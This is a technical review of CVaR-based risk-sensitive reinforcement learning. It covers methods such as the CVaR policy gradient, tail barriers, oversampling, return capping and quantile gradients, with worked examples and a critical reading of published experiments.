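The test problem is buying a house. The price starts at 1, and at each of up to 20 steps the buyer either accepts the current price or pays 0.1 to wait. If the buyer waits, the price rises by 50% with probability 0.65 or falls by 20% with probability 0.35. The discount factor is 0.95. Each trained policy was tested on 1,000 simulated purchases.

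| Method | CVaR limit β | Mean cost | CVaR (worst 10%) | Share of runs at or above β |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy gradient, mean only | none (compared with 1.9) | 0.878 | 2.086 | 5.8% |
| Policy gradient, CVaR constraint | 1.9 | 1.113 | 1.762 | 1.2% |
| Actor-critic, mean only | none (compared with 2.5) | 1.196 | 2.648 | 2.9% |
| Actor-critic, CVaR constraint, updated every step | 2.5 | 1.203 | 2.387 | 3.1% |
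| Actor-critic, CVaR constraint, partly updated per run | 2.5 | 1.217 | 2.389 | 2.6% |

The constraint lowered CVaR by 16% and raised the mean cost by 27% with the policy gradient. It lowered CVaR by about 10% and raised the mean by less than 2% with the actor-critic methods. All the constrained policies met their limits. The choice of training method mattered more than the constraint. Even without a constraint, the policy gradient had a lower mean and a lower CVaR than any of the actor-critic methods.

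The constrained policy gradient also ended up 0.14 below its limit, although the limit was supposedly the reason for its high cost. At a saddle point where the policy is strictly below the limit, μ is zero and the policy minimises the mean cost alone, at least locally. The algorithm had therefore either not converged or stopped at a poor local optimum.

A more basic problem is that these figures don't fit the printed settings, under which the price grows by an average of 25.5% per step, or 19% after discounting. The expected discounted price is therefore at least the initial price of 1, however the buyer times the purchase, and waiting costs extra. Buying immediately always costs exactly 1, which gives the best possible mean and CVaR. The first method's reported mean of 0.878 is about seven standard errors below this minimum, so the experiment presumably used other settings. Its results still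 show that the constraint reduces the tail while making the mean somewhat worse, but they don't show how close the algorithm came to the best trade-off.

### Blending over an endless run

Some systems, such as a factory machine that runs indefinitely, have no final total to measure, but their operators may still care how bad the expensive days are. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies CVaR to the cost of a single step once the system has reached a steady state. The method learns from one continuous run and simultaneously updates an estimate of the VaR, estimates of what each action leads to, and the policy.

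The method can be extended to minimise CVaR plus a multiple of the mean cost. This requires little more than adding the weighted cost to each sample. For a fixed VaR estimate v, each step's cost gets a kinked penalty like the one above, but the policy doesn't have to track the accumulated cost because the penalty applies only to single-step costs. The policy is guaranteed to converge to a locally optimal policy if it gets close enough to that policy sufficiently late in training.

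Their supplementary material compares three objectives on a machine that wears out through six states. Running it costs 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12 on average in the first five states. Replacing it costs 15 on average in any state, and is required in the sixth. Costs vary randomly around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.5, and CVaR covers the most expensive 10% of steps. The weighted objective is CVaR + 0.3 × mean, which corresponds to a blend weight λ of about 0.77.

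With normally distributed costs, the best policy for CVaR runs the machine until replacement is compulsory. The best policies for the mean and for the weighted sum both replace it from the fourth state on. The table also includes the policy between these, which replaces it from the fifth state on. That policy's figures, and the replacement frequencies for all the policies, are calculated from the published transition probabilities.

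| Replace from | Steps that are replacements | Mean cost | CVaR (worst 10%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State 6 (best for CVaR) | 13.6% | 8.13 | 15.22 |
| State 5 | 18.6% | 6.72 | 15.37 |
| State 4 (best for the mean and the weighted sum) | 24.4% | 6.01 | 15.47 |

Replacing the machine earlier reduces the mean cost by 26% and raises CVaR by only 1.6%. Under all three policies, more than 10% of steps are replacements, so the tail consists almost entirely of replacements. Running a worn machine at a cost of 12 therefore adds no more to CVaR than running a new one at 0, which is why the CVaR policy has the higher mean.

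The small differences in CVaR come from random variation in replacement costs. When the machine is replaced less often, the tail includes more of the cheaper replacements, which lowers its average. The pure CVaR objective therefore raises the average cost per step by more than 2 points to lower the tail average by a quarter of a point, a trade few operators would want.

Among these three policies, waiting until state 6 is best for λ above about 0.91, replacing from state 5 is best between 0.87 and 0.91, and replacing from state 4 is best below 0.87. At a weight of 0.77, the blend therefore has the same best policy as the mean alone. The comparison shows how much a pure CVaR objective can waste, but not how well a blend balances conflicting goals.

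The learned policies mostly matched these calculations. In 30 runs of a million steps each, the CVaR version and the weighted version found the best policies for their objectives every time. The version trained on the mean alone found its best policy in 22 runs and replaced the machine one state too early in the other 8. The machine problem violates one of the assumptions behind the convergence proof, so these results support the method only empirically.

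In a second test, a synthetic energy store charges and discharges to meet random demand. One of the best policies cycles through three storage levels and has both the lowest mean cost (7.92) and the lowest CVaR (18.41) of all 216 policies, so it minimizes the blend at any λ. Wang and colleagues calculate this CVaR by pooling the costs from all three levels before taking the worst 10%. Calculating a separate CVaR for each level and averaging the results gives only 13.66, because this takes the worst 10% from each level even if the highest costs are concentrated in one of them.

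Xia and colleagues study the opposite, risk-seeking objective, which is to maximise the average of the highest single-step rewards, and extend it to include the mean. In some of their examples no deterministic policy is optimal, but randomising between two actions is always enough. Randomising can help because the average of the best rewards is a minimum over benchmarks, and so concave in the distribution, whereas CVaR over the worst returns is a maximum.

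A per-step measure also ignores the order in which costs arrive. One machine may break down every tenth day, and another for ten days in a row out of every hundred. Their daily costs have the same mean and CVaR, so every blend of mean and CVaR ranks the machines equally. Over ten days, the first machine breaks down exactly once, while the second may break down every day. A business that can survive one bad day but not ten in a row needs a measure of total cost over a longer period, which requires tracking the running cost again.

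## Training experiments: good episodes that never reach the update

In Chow and Ghavamzadeh's house-buying experiment, every simulated purchase influenced the policy because the objective included the mean cost. When CVaR is the whole objective, only runs in the tail influence the policy. In several experiments, learners failed to find the policy with the best CVaR because their updates ignored successful runs. This problem is separate from ties in CVaR and from cases where inaction really does have the best CVaR.

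### The CVaR policy gradient

A trainable policy has adjustable parameters θ, such as neural network weights, that determine the probability of each action in each state. Policy gradient methods run the policy, estimate which small change in θ would most improve the score, make that change and repeat. *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (Tamar, Glassner and Mannor, 2015) shows how to estimate this change when the score is CVaR.

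Form 2 gives a short derivation. If we hold the benchmark y at the quantile q, CVaR depends on θ only through the expected shortfall E[(q − R)⁺]. (The quantile also moves with θ, but this has no first-order effect because y is already at its best value.) The environment's own probabilities don't depend on θ, so only the action probabilities π contribute:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,E\Big[\mathbf{1}_{R\le q}\,(R-q)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

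Moving θ in the direction of the sum over t makes that episode's actions more probable. With N = 400 and α = 0.05, one update works as follows.

1. Run the current policy for 400 episodes and record the returns.
2. Sort the returns and take the 20th lowest (in general, number αN, rounded up) as the estimated quantile.
3. Discard every episode with a higher return.
4. Give each remaining episode a weight equal to its return minus the quantile. If the quantile is −40, an episode that returned −100 gets a weight of −60, and the 20th episode gets 0.
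5. Multiply each episode's direction by its weight, add up the results, divide by 20 and move θ a small step that way.

No weight is ever positive. The update makes the actions of bad episodes less probable and never directly reinforces a good episode.

The subtraction in step 4 is essential. When the objective is the mean, we can subtract any constant from the returns because the directions average to zero over all episodes, but they don't average to zero over the tail alone. Tamar and colleagues show that without subtracting the quantile, the estimate does not approach the true gradient however many episodes we sample, and the error can be arbitrarily large. With the subtraction, the bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N. They prove that training then converges to a local optimum, assuming among other things that returns are continuous.

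Tamar and colleagues tested the method on Tetris, with scores of 1, 4, 8 and 16 for clearing one to four lines at once. Waiting for a large clearance scores more but lets the stack grow. At α = 0.05, the player trained on CVaR had a better CVaR and a lower mean than the player trained on the mean, and was less prone to creating deep wells. Tetris scores are whole numbers, so they violate the continuity assumption, but the researchers saw no problem in practice. However, they started both players from a policy already partly trained on the mean.

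### When the update vanishes

Suppose 100 of the 400 episodes return −32 and the other 300 do better. The 20th lowest return is −32, so the estimated quantile is −32. The 100 bad episodes each get a weight of −32 − (−32) = 0, and step 3 discards the rest. The update is therefore zero, no matter how good the other 300 episodes were.

This correctly reflects the objective, because the policy's CVaR stays at −32 after any small change in θ that leaves more than 5% of episodes at that return. Tamar and colleagues suggest adding a little smooth noise to discrete returns, which restores the continuity their theory needs. But the weights of the tied episodes would then be only about as large as the noise, so they would push the policy away from −32 only weakly.

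Greenberg and colleagues call such a block of identical worst returns a *tail barrier*. Let β be the share of episodes stuck at the worst return, with β larger than α. The learner escapes if a batch happens to contain so few stuck episodes that its estimated quantile lies above the stuck return. Their theorem bounds the probability of this happening at least once in the next n updates:

$$P(\text{escape within } n \text{ updates}) \le n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}.$$

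An escape requires fewer than αN stuck episodes in a batch where we expect βN. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample fraction differs from its expected value, limits the chance of this to at most exp(−2N(β − α)²). If no escape occurs, the update is zero, so the next batch comes from the same policy and has the same chance of an escape. Summing this bound over n batches gives the factor n.

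In their example, α = 0.05, β = 0.25, N = 400 and n = 10⁶. A batch contains 100 stuck episodes on average, and an escape needs 19 or fewer. The exponent is 2 × 400 × 0.2² = 32, so the chance of an escape in one update is at most e⁻³², or about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Over a million updates, the bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸, which is consistent with their figure of less than 10⁻⁷. An escape would also provide only one useful update, and the learner could easily get stuck again afterward.

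Larger batches make it even less likely that a good episode reaches the update, because the share of stuck episodes in a large batch is rarely far from its expected value. When β is close to α, the bound becomes uninformative, and at β = 0.10 it exceeds 1 after eight updates. But the exact chance of 19 or fewer stuck episodes is still only about one in 10,000 per batch, so a run of a few hundred updates, as many are, will probably never include such a batch.

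The proof assumes that the policy doesn't change when the gradient is zero. Greenberg and colleagues trained with Adam, an optimiser whose momentum keeps moving the policy in the direction of earlier gradients for a while. The policy still remained stuck in their experiment. They find this unsurprising, since the earlier gradients had pushed it towards the behaviour it was stuck in.

### Half the episodes succeed and none count

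The experiment used the Guarded Maze from the start of the report, where the guard on the short route charges a fee in 20% of episodes, which averages 6.4 points per crossing. Total step costs are capped at 32 points, so an agent that reaches neither the target nor the guard gets a return of −32. Each method trained its agent for 250 updates of 400 episodes each, with α = 0.05.

| Training method | Mean return | CVaR (worst 5%) | What the agent learned |
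| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy gradient on the mean | 4 | −63 | Short route |
| CVaR policy gradient | −32 | −32 | Never reaches the target |
| Greenberg and colleagues' method | 2 | −7 | Long route |

The standard method learned to stay away from both the guard and the target, which is 31 points better on CVaR than taking the short route but 25 points worse than taking the long route.

At the start of training, when actions were nearly random, about 70% of episodes reached the target by the short route and 10% by the long one. The worst 5% were mostly encounters with the guard or failures to reach the target. The standard method learned to avoid the guarded zone, and as the short route became rarer, the long route's share rose to as much as half the episodes around the 15th batch. None of these long-route episodes were among the 20 that each update used. After about ten updates, all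 20 returned −32 in most batches, so the gradient was zero. In the 30th batch, about 90% of episodes returned −32. An occasional penalized encounter with the guard would produce a gradient, but it would only teach the agent to avoid the zone.

Greenberg and colleagues also tried *distributional reinforcement learning*, which learns the whole distribution of returns for each action. When they used CVaR to choose actions both during and after training, the agent again scored −32 on both measures, so the problem is not confined to policy gradients.

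In *Return Capping*, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) point out that staying put has a better CVaR than the short route because of the 32-point limit on step penalties. They removed the limit, so an agent that never reached the target lost about 160 points, far more than the short route's average loss in its worst 5% of runs. Even so, the CVaR policy gradient didn't learn to reach the target in any of their six training runs, so the limit alone doesn't explain the failure. Their repeated runs also show how results vary from one training run to another, which the original evidence doesn't, because its reported spread is across test episodes.

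Luo and Delage saw the same failure in a related maze in 2026 and also attribute it to a flat tail. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) traces the flat tail to the start of training, when a random policy often reaches neither the goal nor the risky square and so gets the same low return many times. But in a road-navigation task used by Mead and colleagues, where journey costs vary from run to run, the CVaR policy gradient converged, though slowly.

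### Hard conditions instead of bad decisions

An episode can go badly because conditions were hard or because the agent acted poorly. The worst 5% of returns include both kinds of episode. Greenberg and colleagues wanted to train the agent on many episodes with hard conditions, including those in which it acted well, so they changed the training in two ways.

The first change is to start with a tail fraction of 1, which is ordinary training on the mean, and lower it steadily. At update m out of M, the learner uses

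$$\alpha' = \max\Big\{\alpha,\; 1-(1-\alpha)\frac{m}{0.8\,M}\Big\}.$$

With M = 250, α′ is 0.525 at update 100 and reaches 0.05 at update 200, where it stays. While α′ is larger than the share of stuck episodes, better episodes enter the update and the gradient doesn't vanish. The last 50 updates use the real α, so the final objective is still CVaR.

The second change is to oversample hard conditions with the *cross-entropy method*, a technique for generating rare events. In the maze, the sampler controls the probability that the guard is present and the average fee. After each batch, it shifts these settings towards the conditions in the episodes with the lowest returns, so the hard conditions don't have to be identified in advance. A fifth of each batch still comes from the true distribution, in case different conditions become hard as the policy changes. Each oversampled episode gets a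 correction weight equal to the true probability of its conditions divided by their probability under the sampler.

Oversampling also makes better use of the data. Greenberg and colleagues prove that if every episode came directly from the tail and the quantile estimate were exact, the variance of the gradient estimate would fall to at most a fraction α of its usual value, which is at least a twentyfold reduction at α = 0.05. A real sampler only approximates the tail, so the actual gain is smaller.

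### Neither change works alone in the maze

Oversampling without gradually lowering α left successful episodes out of the update, just as the standard method did. When α was gradually lowered without oversampling, successful episodes entered the update, but the agent settled on the risky short route. The agent learned the long route only when both techniques were used.

A rough calculation shows why lowering α gradually can fail. Without a fee, the short route returns about 10.4 on average, so for α′ of 0.2 or more its CVaR is roughly 10.4 − 6.4/α′, ignoring differences in starting position and other small variations. This drops below the long route's mean of 2 at α′ ≈ 0.76, or after about 50 updates. From then on the long route scores better under the objective, but the agent may already have stopped trying it. Greenberg and colleagues observed that the long route no longer appeared in the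 batches once α′ was low enough to discourage the short route. Starting from a policy trained on the mean has the same drawback. Mead and colleagues warn more generally that the policy may get stuck at the mean-optimal solution when it differs enough from the CVaR-optimal one.

It is less clear why oversampling fixes this. Greenberg and colleagues explain that the sampler keeps the agent risk-averse while α′ is still high. But exact correction weights would cancel the oversampling on average, leaving the expected update the same as with gradual lowering alone, so the benefit must come from something else. One possibility is that the agent sees many more costly encounters with the guard, so its estimates of their effect are less noisy. Another is that Greenberg and colleagues limit the correction weights to between 1/5 and 5 for numerical stability. Any condition oversampled more than fivefold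 then counts for more than it should, which makes the training more cautious than α′ alone would make it. The maze ablations can't separate these two effects.

### Driving and servers

In the driving experiment, the agent's car follows an erratic leader for 30 seconds. Every 1.5 seconds the leader picks a random manoeuvre, with a 0.2% chance of an emergency brake, so about 4% of episodes contain one. The agent sees the leader's position and speed with a delay of 0.7 seconds. It is penalised for things such as falling far behind, leaving its lane or colliding. At α = 0.01, the combined method had a CVaR cost 28% lower than the baselines. It kept slightly more distance than the policy trained on the mean, used the accelerator and brake less, and avoided that policy's rare accidents. The standard CVaR method stayed too far back and did worse than the mean-trained policy even on CVaR.

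In the server experiment, an agent manages between three and ten servers for an hour. Requests arrive at an average of three per second, and a server takes one second on average to handle each. About once in 72 episodes, an event doubles the arrival rate, which then falls back over several minutes. A new server takes two minutes to start. The cost is the total waiting time plus a charge for every server in use, and α is again 0.01.

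The standard CVaR method kept eight servers running at all times. The combined method ran five by default and added more during a peak. The policy trained on the mean ran four and also added more when needed. The combined method's CVaR cost was 17% lower than the standard method's and 44% lower than the mean-trained policy's. Its average cost was 33% lower than the standard method's and 7% higher than the mean-trained policy's. Compared with training on the mean, running eight servers all the time therefore cut the CVaR cost by about a third but raised the average cost by about 60%.

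The excessive caution of running eight servers came from failed learning rather than from the CVaR objective. CVaR ignores ordinary hours, but idle servers also cost money during the worst hours, because even an hour with a peak is mostly ordinary. CVaR therefore favors a policy that runs five servers and reacts quickly, and the combined method scored better on CVaR. With 400 episodes per batch and α = 0.01, the standard method keeps only four episodes, and the one at the quantile has a weight of zero, so each update depends on at most three episodes.

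In all three experiments, the standard method produced an overcautious policy, while the combined method produced a policy with both a better CVaR and a better mean. A designer should check whether any other available policy has a better CVaR before adding the mean to the objective to reduce such caution. If one does, the training has failed to optimize CVaR, which was its objective.

Mead and colleagues found similar caution in a version of the betting game with six even-money bets, a winning probability of 0.8 and α = 0.2. The CVaR policy gradient learned to bet almost nothing, although much better policies exist. Besides the flat tail, a learner that changes one bet at a time faces another obstacle, because adding a single bet lowers CVaR. If a player who never bets stakes one token in one round, they lose it in 20% of games, which fill the whole tail, so CVaR falls from 0 to −1. Staking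 one token in all six rounds raises CVaR to about 0.8, because a typical bad game still contains more wins than losses.

### Control over training conditions

The combined method requires at least partial control over training conditions. Someone has to choose which conditions the sampler can vary and describe them with a family of probability distributions. Such control is straightforward in a simulator, and Greenberg and colleagues argue that it is often possible in the physical world too, where, for example, a company training a self-driving car can collect more data at dangerous hours. It is much harder when the main source of risk is something like a financial market, or when the data already exist. Luo and Delage left the method out of their comparison because it needs this control.

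The method can work with an imperfect choice of distribution. In the server experiment, the sampler could make peaks more frequent but couldn't ensure exactly one per episode, and CVaR still improved. But the method was more sensitive to its settings in this experiment. The sampler normally learns from at least the worst 20% of each batch, and when Greenberg and colleagues raised this share to 30%, the sampler failed to shift towards the hard episodes.

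## Training experiments: using every episode while still optimising CVaR

Greenberg and colleagues' method requires control over the training conditions. Later researchers removed this requirement. Without changing the environment, they changed how the learner uses each episode so that good episodes also contribute to the update while CVaR remains the objective.

### Mixing and reweighting

*A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* builds the policy from two parts, one trained to maximise the mean return and one adjustable. In state s, the agent follows the adjustable part with probability w(s) and the mean-trained part otherwise. The CVaR policy gradient trains w(s) and the adjustable part using only the worst episodes, but every stored episode helps to train the mean-trained part. Because the mean-trained part often reaches the goal,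 the worst episodes are no longer all alike and the gradient doesn't vanish.

In a six-by-six version of the guarded maze, where the researchers supplied the mean-optimal policy in advance, w(s) ended up high only near the start, where the safe route splits from the short one. The method relies on caution mattering in a few states and the mean-optimal action being right everywhere else. Mead and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated lunar lander, where the safest landing zone and the one that is best on average are on opposite sides, and it converged to the mean-optimal policy.

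*Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization via Predictive CVaR Policy Gradient* (Kim and Min, 2024) instead reweights the individual costs within an episode. At each step, a second model predicts the chance that the episode will end in the tail, and the learner multiplies that step's cost by this chance. Two episodes that are identical up to step 10 therefore have the same weighted costs for those ten steps, even if only one of them ends in the tail.

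They tested this on a continuous form of blackjack. The player draws random numbers between 0 and 4, keeps the total when they stop, and incurs a penalty of about 30 if they pass 21. At α = 0.1, the best policy stops at around 14.2. Near that point, their gradient estimate had a variance of 6.7, compared with about 24 for two methods that use only tail episodes. Their other experiment, on stock trading, maximised the mean plus 0.1 × CVaR, which is a blend with λ of about 0.09, so its good results provide little evidence about pure CVaR.

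### Capping the returns

Mead and colleagues keep every episode, replace any return above a cap C with C itself, and maximise the mean of the result:

$$J_C = E[\min(R, C)].$$

In the robot example at α = 0.05, the VaR is 10. With the cap at 10, on-time runs count as 10, late runs stay at 10 and dropped parcels stay at −50, so the capped mean is 0.02 × (−50) + 0.98 × 10 = 8.8. A run without a dropped parcel is now above average, so the update can make its actions more probable, which the CVaR policy gradient never does.

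Form 2 explains why the capped mean is a sensible objective. Since y − (y − R)⁺ is the same as min(R, y), we can rewrite the expression inside form 2 as

$$y - \frac{1}{\alpha}E[(y-R)^+] = \frac{E[\min(R,y)] - (1-\alpha)\,y}{\alpha}.$$

For the robot this gives (8.8 − 9.5)/0.05 = −14, as before. Once y is fixed, the policy affects only the capped mean.

The remaining question is which cap to use. Mead and colleagues prove that the VaR of a CVaR-optimal policy works. Call this value q\*. The capped mean is the average of the capped quantiles, which we can split at α:

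$$E[\min(R,q^*)] = \int_0^\alpha \min(q_u(R),q^*)\,du + \int_\alpha^1 \min(q_u(R),q^*)\,du.$$

The left integral is at most α times the policy's CVaR, which is at most α times the best CVaR. The right integral is at most (1 − α)q\*. The CVaR-optimal policy reaches both upper bounds, because its quantiles up to level α are no higher than q\* and its other quantiles are no lower. Any policy that maximises the capped mean must therefore reach both bounds too, and a policy that reaches the bound on the left integral has the best CVaR.

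The method also spreads the capped return over the steps of an episode, so that the learner can tell which actions mattered. If the rewards up to step t add up to R_t, step t earns min(R_t, C) − min(R_{t−1}, C). Once the running total is above the cap, further gains earn nothing. Luo and Delage point out that these adjusted rewards add up to the capped return only without discounting, but Mead and colleagues list a discount factor of 0.99 for all their experiments.

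### Where the cap comes from

Nobody knows q\* before training. Mead and colleagues estimate it from the VaR of the current policy, moving the cap part of the way there after each batch and never letting it fall below a floor F:

$$C \leftarrow \max\{F,\; C + \eta\,(\mathrm{VaR} - C)\}.$$

The step size η was 0.2 in three of their tasks, 0.6 in another and 0.8 in the last.

Without a floor, capping would have the same problem with flat tails as the CVaR policy gradient. If the worst 5% of episodes all return −161, the VaR is −161, the cap falls to −161, and every episode then counts as −161. The floor has to be high enough to separate success from inaction, but the proof applies only if it is no higher than q\*. The CVaR of any available policy satisfies this upper limit, since it can't exceed the best CVaR, which can't exceed q\*. The CVaR of doing nothing is usually easy to work out, but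 a floor exactly there would give inaction the highest possible capped score. Mead and colleagues therefore recommend a floor slightly above it, assuming that a problem worth solving has a policy that does better than doing nothing.

In their version of the continuous maze, an agent that wanders until the limit of 161 steps loses 161 points, and the floor is −151. While the cap is at the floor, the first 151 steps carry no penalty, so the agent gains by reaching the target but has no reason to prefer the short route. The guard hardly matters yet, because a short-route run falls below −151 only if the fee exceeds roughly 160 points, which happens in about one crossing in 750. As more episodes reach the target, the VaR rises and so does the cap. Once the cap reaches about −34, the 5% VaR of the short route, one crossing in twenty ends below it, by 32 points on average. The short route is then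 about 1.6 points worse than a route that always finishes above the cap.

The proof doesn't cover this moving cap, which is calculated from the current policy rather than the optimal one. Suppose the current policy returns −120 in 4% of runs and 100 in the rest. Its 5% VaR is 100, so the cap settles at 100. With that cap, the policy's capped mean is 91.2 and Idle's is 0. A learner that starts with this policy therefore has no incentive to switch to Idle, even though the policy's CVaR is −76 and Idle's is 0. A floor on the cap doesn't help, because the cap is already too high.

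### Results for return capping

Mead and colleagues trained their agents with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard policy gradient method that limits how far each update moves the policy. For a fair comparison, they also built CVaR-PPO, which applies PPO only to the worst episodes. It is a stronger baseline than the original CVaR policy gradient, which failed in both the continuous maze and the betting game.

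| Task | α | Floor | Return capping | CVaR-PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Betting game, six bets | 0.2 | 0 | Best CVaR of all methods | Lower CVaR |
| Road navigation | 0.05 | −256 | Learns at about the same speed as CVaR-PPO | Two of eight runs never reach the destination |
| Continuous maze | 0.05 | −151 | Safe route in all six runs | Safe route in two runs, short route in one, no route in three |
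| Discrete maze | 0.2 | −90 | Safe route, in about half as many steps of training | Safe route |
| Lunar lander | 0.2 | 200 | Lands on the safe side | Lands on the safe side, but too cautiously, and stops improving |

The main plot for road navigation leaves out the two failed CVaR-PPO runs, though the appendix includes them. Without those runs, capping and CVaR-PPO learn at about the same speed, so the advantage of capping on this task is reliability.

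The maze results are the clearest evidence that good episodes matter. In the discrete version, the short route takes 6 steps and the safe route takes 14, so an agent that acts almost at random finds the short route far more often. CVaR-PPO still found the safe route, perhaps because α was 0.2 and each update kept a fifth of the episodes. In the continuous version, where α was 0.05, it usually didn't find the safe route.

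The floor is the method's weak point. Mead and colleagues compared several floors in each task. In the betting game, the best floor was the optimal policy's VaR, 16, although every floor they tried beat the other methods. In road navigation, the floor hardly mattered. In both mazes, the low floors worked, but with a floor at the optimal policy's VaR, the agent learned to take the short route. They suggest that a high cap makes route length count too early, so the agent settles on the simpler route before it has discovered the safe one. In the lander task, a floor based on doing nothing didn't work consistently, so they used the CVaR of the mean-optimal policy. Finding that policy first took 400,000 training steps.

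The proof holds for all of these floors, so it doesn't help in choosing among them. A designer has to try several and measure CVaR on fresh episodes to see which worked.

### Adding a gradient for the tail quantiles

Luo and Delage maximise

$$(1-\omega)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) + \omega\,E_{\beta}\big[\mathrm{VaR}_\beta(R)\big], \qquad \beta \text{ uniform between } 0 \text{ and } \alpha.$$

The average in the second term runs only over quantiles in the tail, so by form 1 it is also CVaR. The sum therefore equals CVaR for every ω and does not include the overall mean, although it resembles a mean–CVaR blend. The two terms differ only in how the learner estimates their gradients. It uses the ordinary CVaR policy gradient for the CVaR term and draws on every episode for the quantile term, as follows.

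1. The learner keeps estimates of the quantiles of the remaining return from each state. At the start of an episode it draws a level β from the tail and takes the β-quantile as a target.
2. After each step, it subtracts the reward from the target. It then finds the level at which the new state's quantile matches what is still needed. Good luck lowers this level, and bad luck raises it.
3. In the simplest version, an action scores β if the outcome reaches the current quantile and β − 1 if it falls short. The update makes actions with high scores more probable.

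At β = 0.05, an episode that reaches the quantile scores 0.05 and one that falls short scores −0.95. An action's average score is zero if it falls short 5% of the time, so the action gains probability if it falls short less often. Good episodes now contribute many small positive scores, but an outcome far above the quantile gets the same score as one just above it.

The learner tracks ten quantile levels, from 0.05 to 0.95. In the maze, where α = 0.1, only the 0.05 level lies inside the tail, so the quantile term is effectively a single VaR there, and the CVaR term has to cover the outcomes below it. Luo and Delage weighted the two terms equally throughout training in the maze. In the other two tasks, they reduced ω, the weight on the quantile term, to zero partway through, so the final stage is ordinary CVaR training. It is an open question whether the quantile updates converge on their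 own.

The experiments ran each method ten times on three tasks, with 20 episodes per update. At α = 0.1, each plain CVaR gradient update therefore depends on at most one episode.

| Task | Plain CVaR gradient | Predictive reweighting | Return capping | Quantile gradient added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maze, α = 0.1 | Fails | Improves, then fails | High return, but the safe route in only some runs | Quickly settles on the safe route |
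| Lunar lander, α = 0.2 | Slower to improve | Fails | High return, less reliable at landing on the safe side | Slightly higher return, nearly always lands on the safe side |
| Inverted pendulum, α = 0.2 | Slow, but avoids the noisy zone | High return, often in the noisy zone | High return, often in the noisy zone | High return, avoids the noisy zone |

In the pendulum task, the agent balances a pole on a cart for up to 300 steps and earns one point per step. Once the cart moves slightly to the right, each reward also contains random noise with a standard deviation of 10. The noise averages zero, so only a risk-averse agent has a reason to avoid it.

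The maze comparison with return capping is not decisive. Luo and Delage fixed the cap at 0, roughly the VaR of the optimal policy, and Mead and colleagues' agents had learned the short route with that kind of cap. Luo and Delage also removed PPO's limit on update size from every method. Their results show that the quantile gradient works without a cap, but a low floor on the cap might have made return capping more reliable too.

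Luo and Delage left out two standard tasks, in which a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated cheetah can run forwards or backwards. The 2024 work on mixing had used both, with noisy rewards on one side of the start. Robots trained with the plain CVaR gradient stayed near the start, while those trained with the mixture moved away from the noisy side. Luo and Delage observed that policies in these tasks may earn high returns while wandering near the start, which makes it hard to say what risk-averse behaviour should look like. Staying near the start may therefore result from the rewards rather than from a failure to optimise CVaR.

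### Better training, same ties

These methods fix the learning process but do not remove CVaR's indifference to outcomes outside the tail. If two policies differ only in their returns above the cap, min(R, C) has the same distribution under both, so their capped means are equal. Their quantiles up to level α are also equal, so the quantile gradient does not favour either policy.

Return capping removes the differences between returns above the cap. Suppose a second robot drops its parcel as often as the first but is late in all its other runs. Both robots have a capped mean of 8.8 and a CVaR of −14, although the first has an ordinary mean of 17.8 and the second has one of 8.8. Return capping uses all of the first robot's on-time runs, but their capped returns show only that each run returned at least 10. In the continuous maze, the VaR of the optimal policy is −3.7. Reaching the target in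 12 steps returns 4 and taking 19 steps returns −3, but with the cap both count as −3.7.

Policy mixing is a partial exception. In a state that only good runs reach, no tail episode updates w(s), so the mean-trained part may keep its initial influence. That could break some ties in favour of the mean, but it would be a side effect of the policy's structure and would depend on the initial weights.

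In practice, all of these methods can raise the mean a great deal, because the policies they replace were so poor. The mean is never lower than CVaR, and the two are equal for a passive policy with a guaranteed return, so any policy with a higher CVaR than the passive one must also have a higher mean. An agent that learns to bet sensibly, or to reach the target instead of wandering, improves both measures even though the objective gives the mean no weight.

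The two lander experiments help separate this by-product from a real preference for a better mean. In Luo and Delage's version, landing on the right adds noise that averages zero, so a good landing on the left is best for both the mean and CVaR. Their higher average returns come from better landings. Mead and colleagues noticed that this kind of task doesn't force a choice between the mean and CVaR, and added 70 points to the average reward for landing on the right. Their capped agent still lands on the left and gives up those 70 points, as a CVaR objective requires.

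A higher mean can even indicate that training has failed. The learner stuck at a cap of 100 had a mean of 91.2 but a worse CVaR than Idle, and the maze agents that took the short route also had the better mean. None of these experiments tests whether a method breaks ties. That would require offering the agent policies with equal tails but different outcomes outside the tail, and checking which one it learns.

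Some researchers change the objective instead. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) describes training a four-legged robot to maximise its mean return under a CVaR constraint, and contrasts this with methods such as return capping that maximise CVaR directly.

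## Training experiments: objectives that weight the whole distribution

Unlike return capping and quantile gradients, a mean–CVaR blend rewards a learner for improving its ordinary runs. The cleanest test of what the mean adds is to train one algorithm separately on the mean, on CVaR and on the blend, then measure each policy's average and tail return. Moghimi and Ku did this for two tasks in *Beyond CVaR*.

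### Learning the distribution of returns

Their algorithm uses distributional reinforcement learning, with 50 quantiles representing the distribution of returns for each action in each state. After each step, it moves the quantiles for the previous state and action towards the reward just received plus the discounted quantiles for the next state. It therefore learns from every step, regardless of how the episode ends.

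The algorithm alternates between two tasks.

1. It holds a utility function h fixed and learns the policy with the highest expected utility. If s is the reward so far, c the current discount and G the return still to come, it picks the action with the highest E[h(s + cG)].
2. It reads the quantiles of the return from the starting state and rebuilds h from them.

For a blend, h is the kinked utility function described earlier, with the kink at the current estimate of the α-quantile. With exact computation, no round lowers the objective, but the process may stop before reaching the best policy. The same kind of alternation stopped at policy C even though Idle scored higher. Moghimi and Ku acknowledge this limit and reject a full search as requiring too much computation for a general spectral measure, whose utility function can have many kinks. A blend's utility function has only one kink, so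 a search over a single number would be enough.

The agent therefore learns from good episodes, unlike with the CVaR policy gradient. With pure CVaR, however, it is indifferent between actions that are certain to finish above the kink, so some of what it learns from those episodes has no effect on its choices. That information does affect its choices when λ is below 1.

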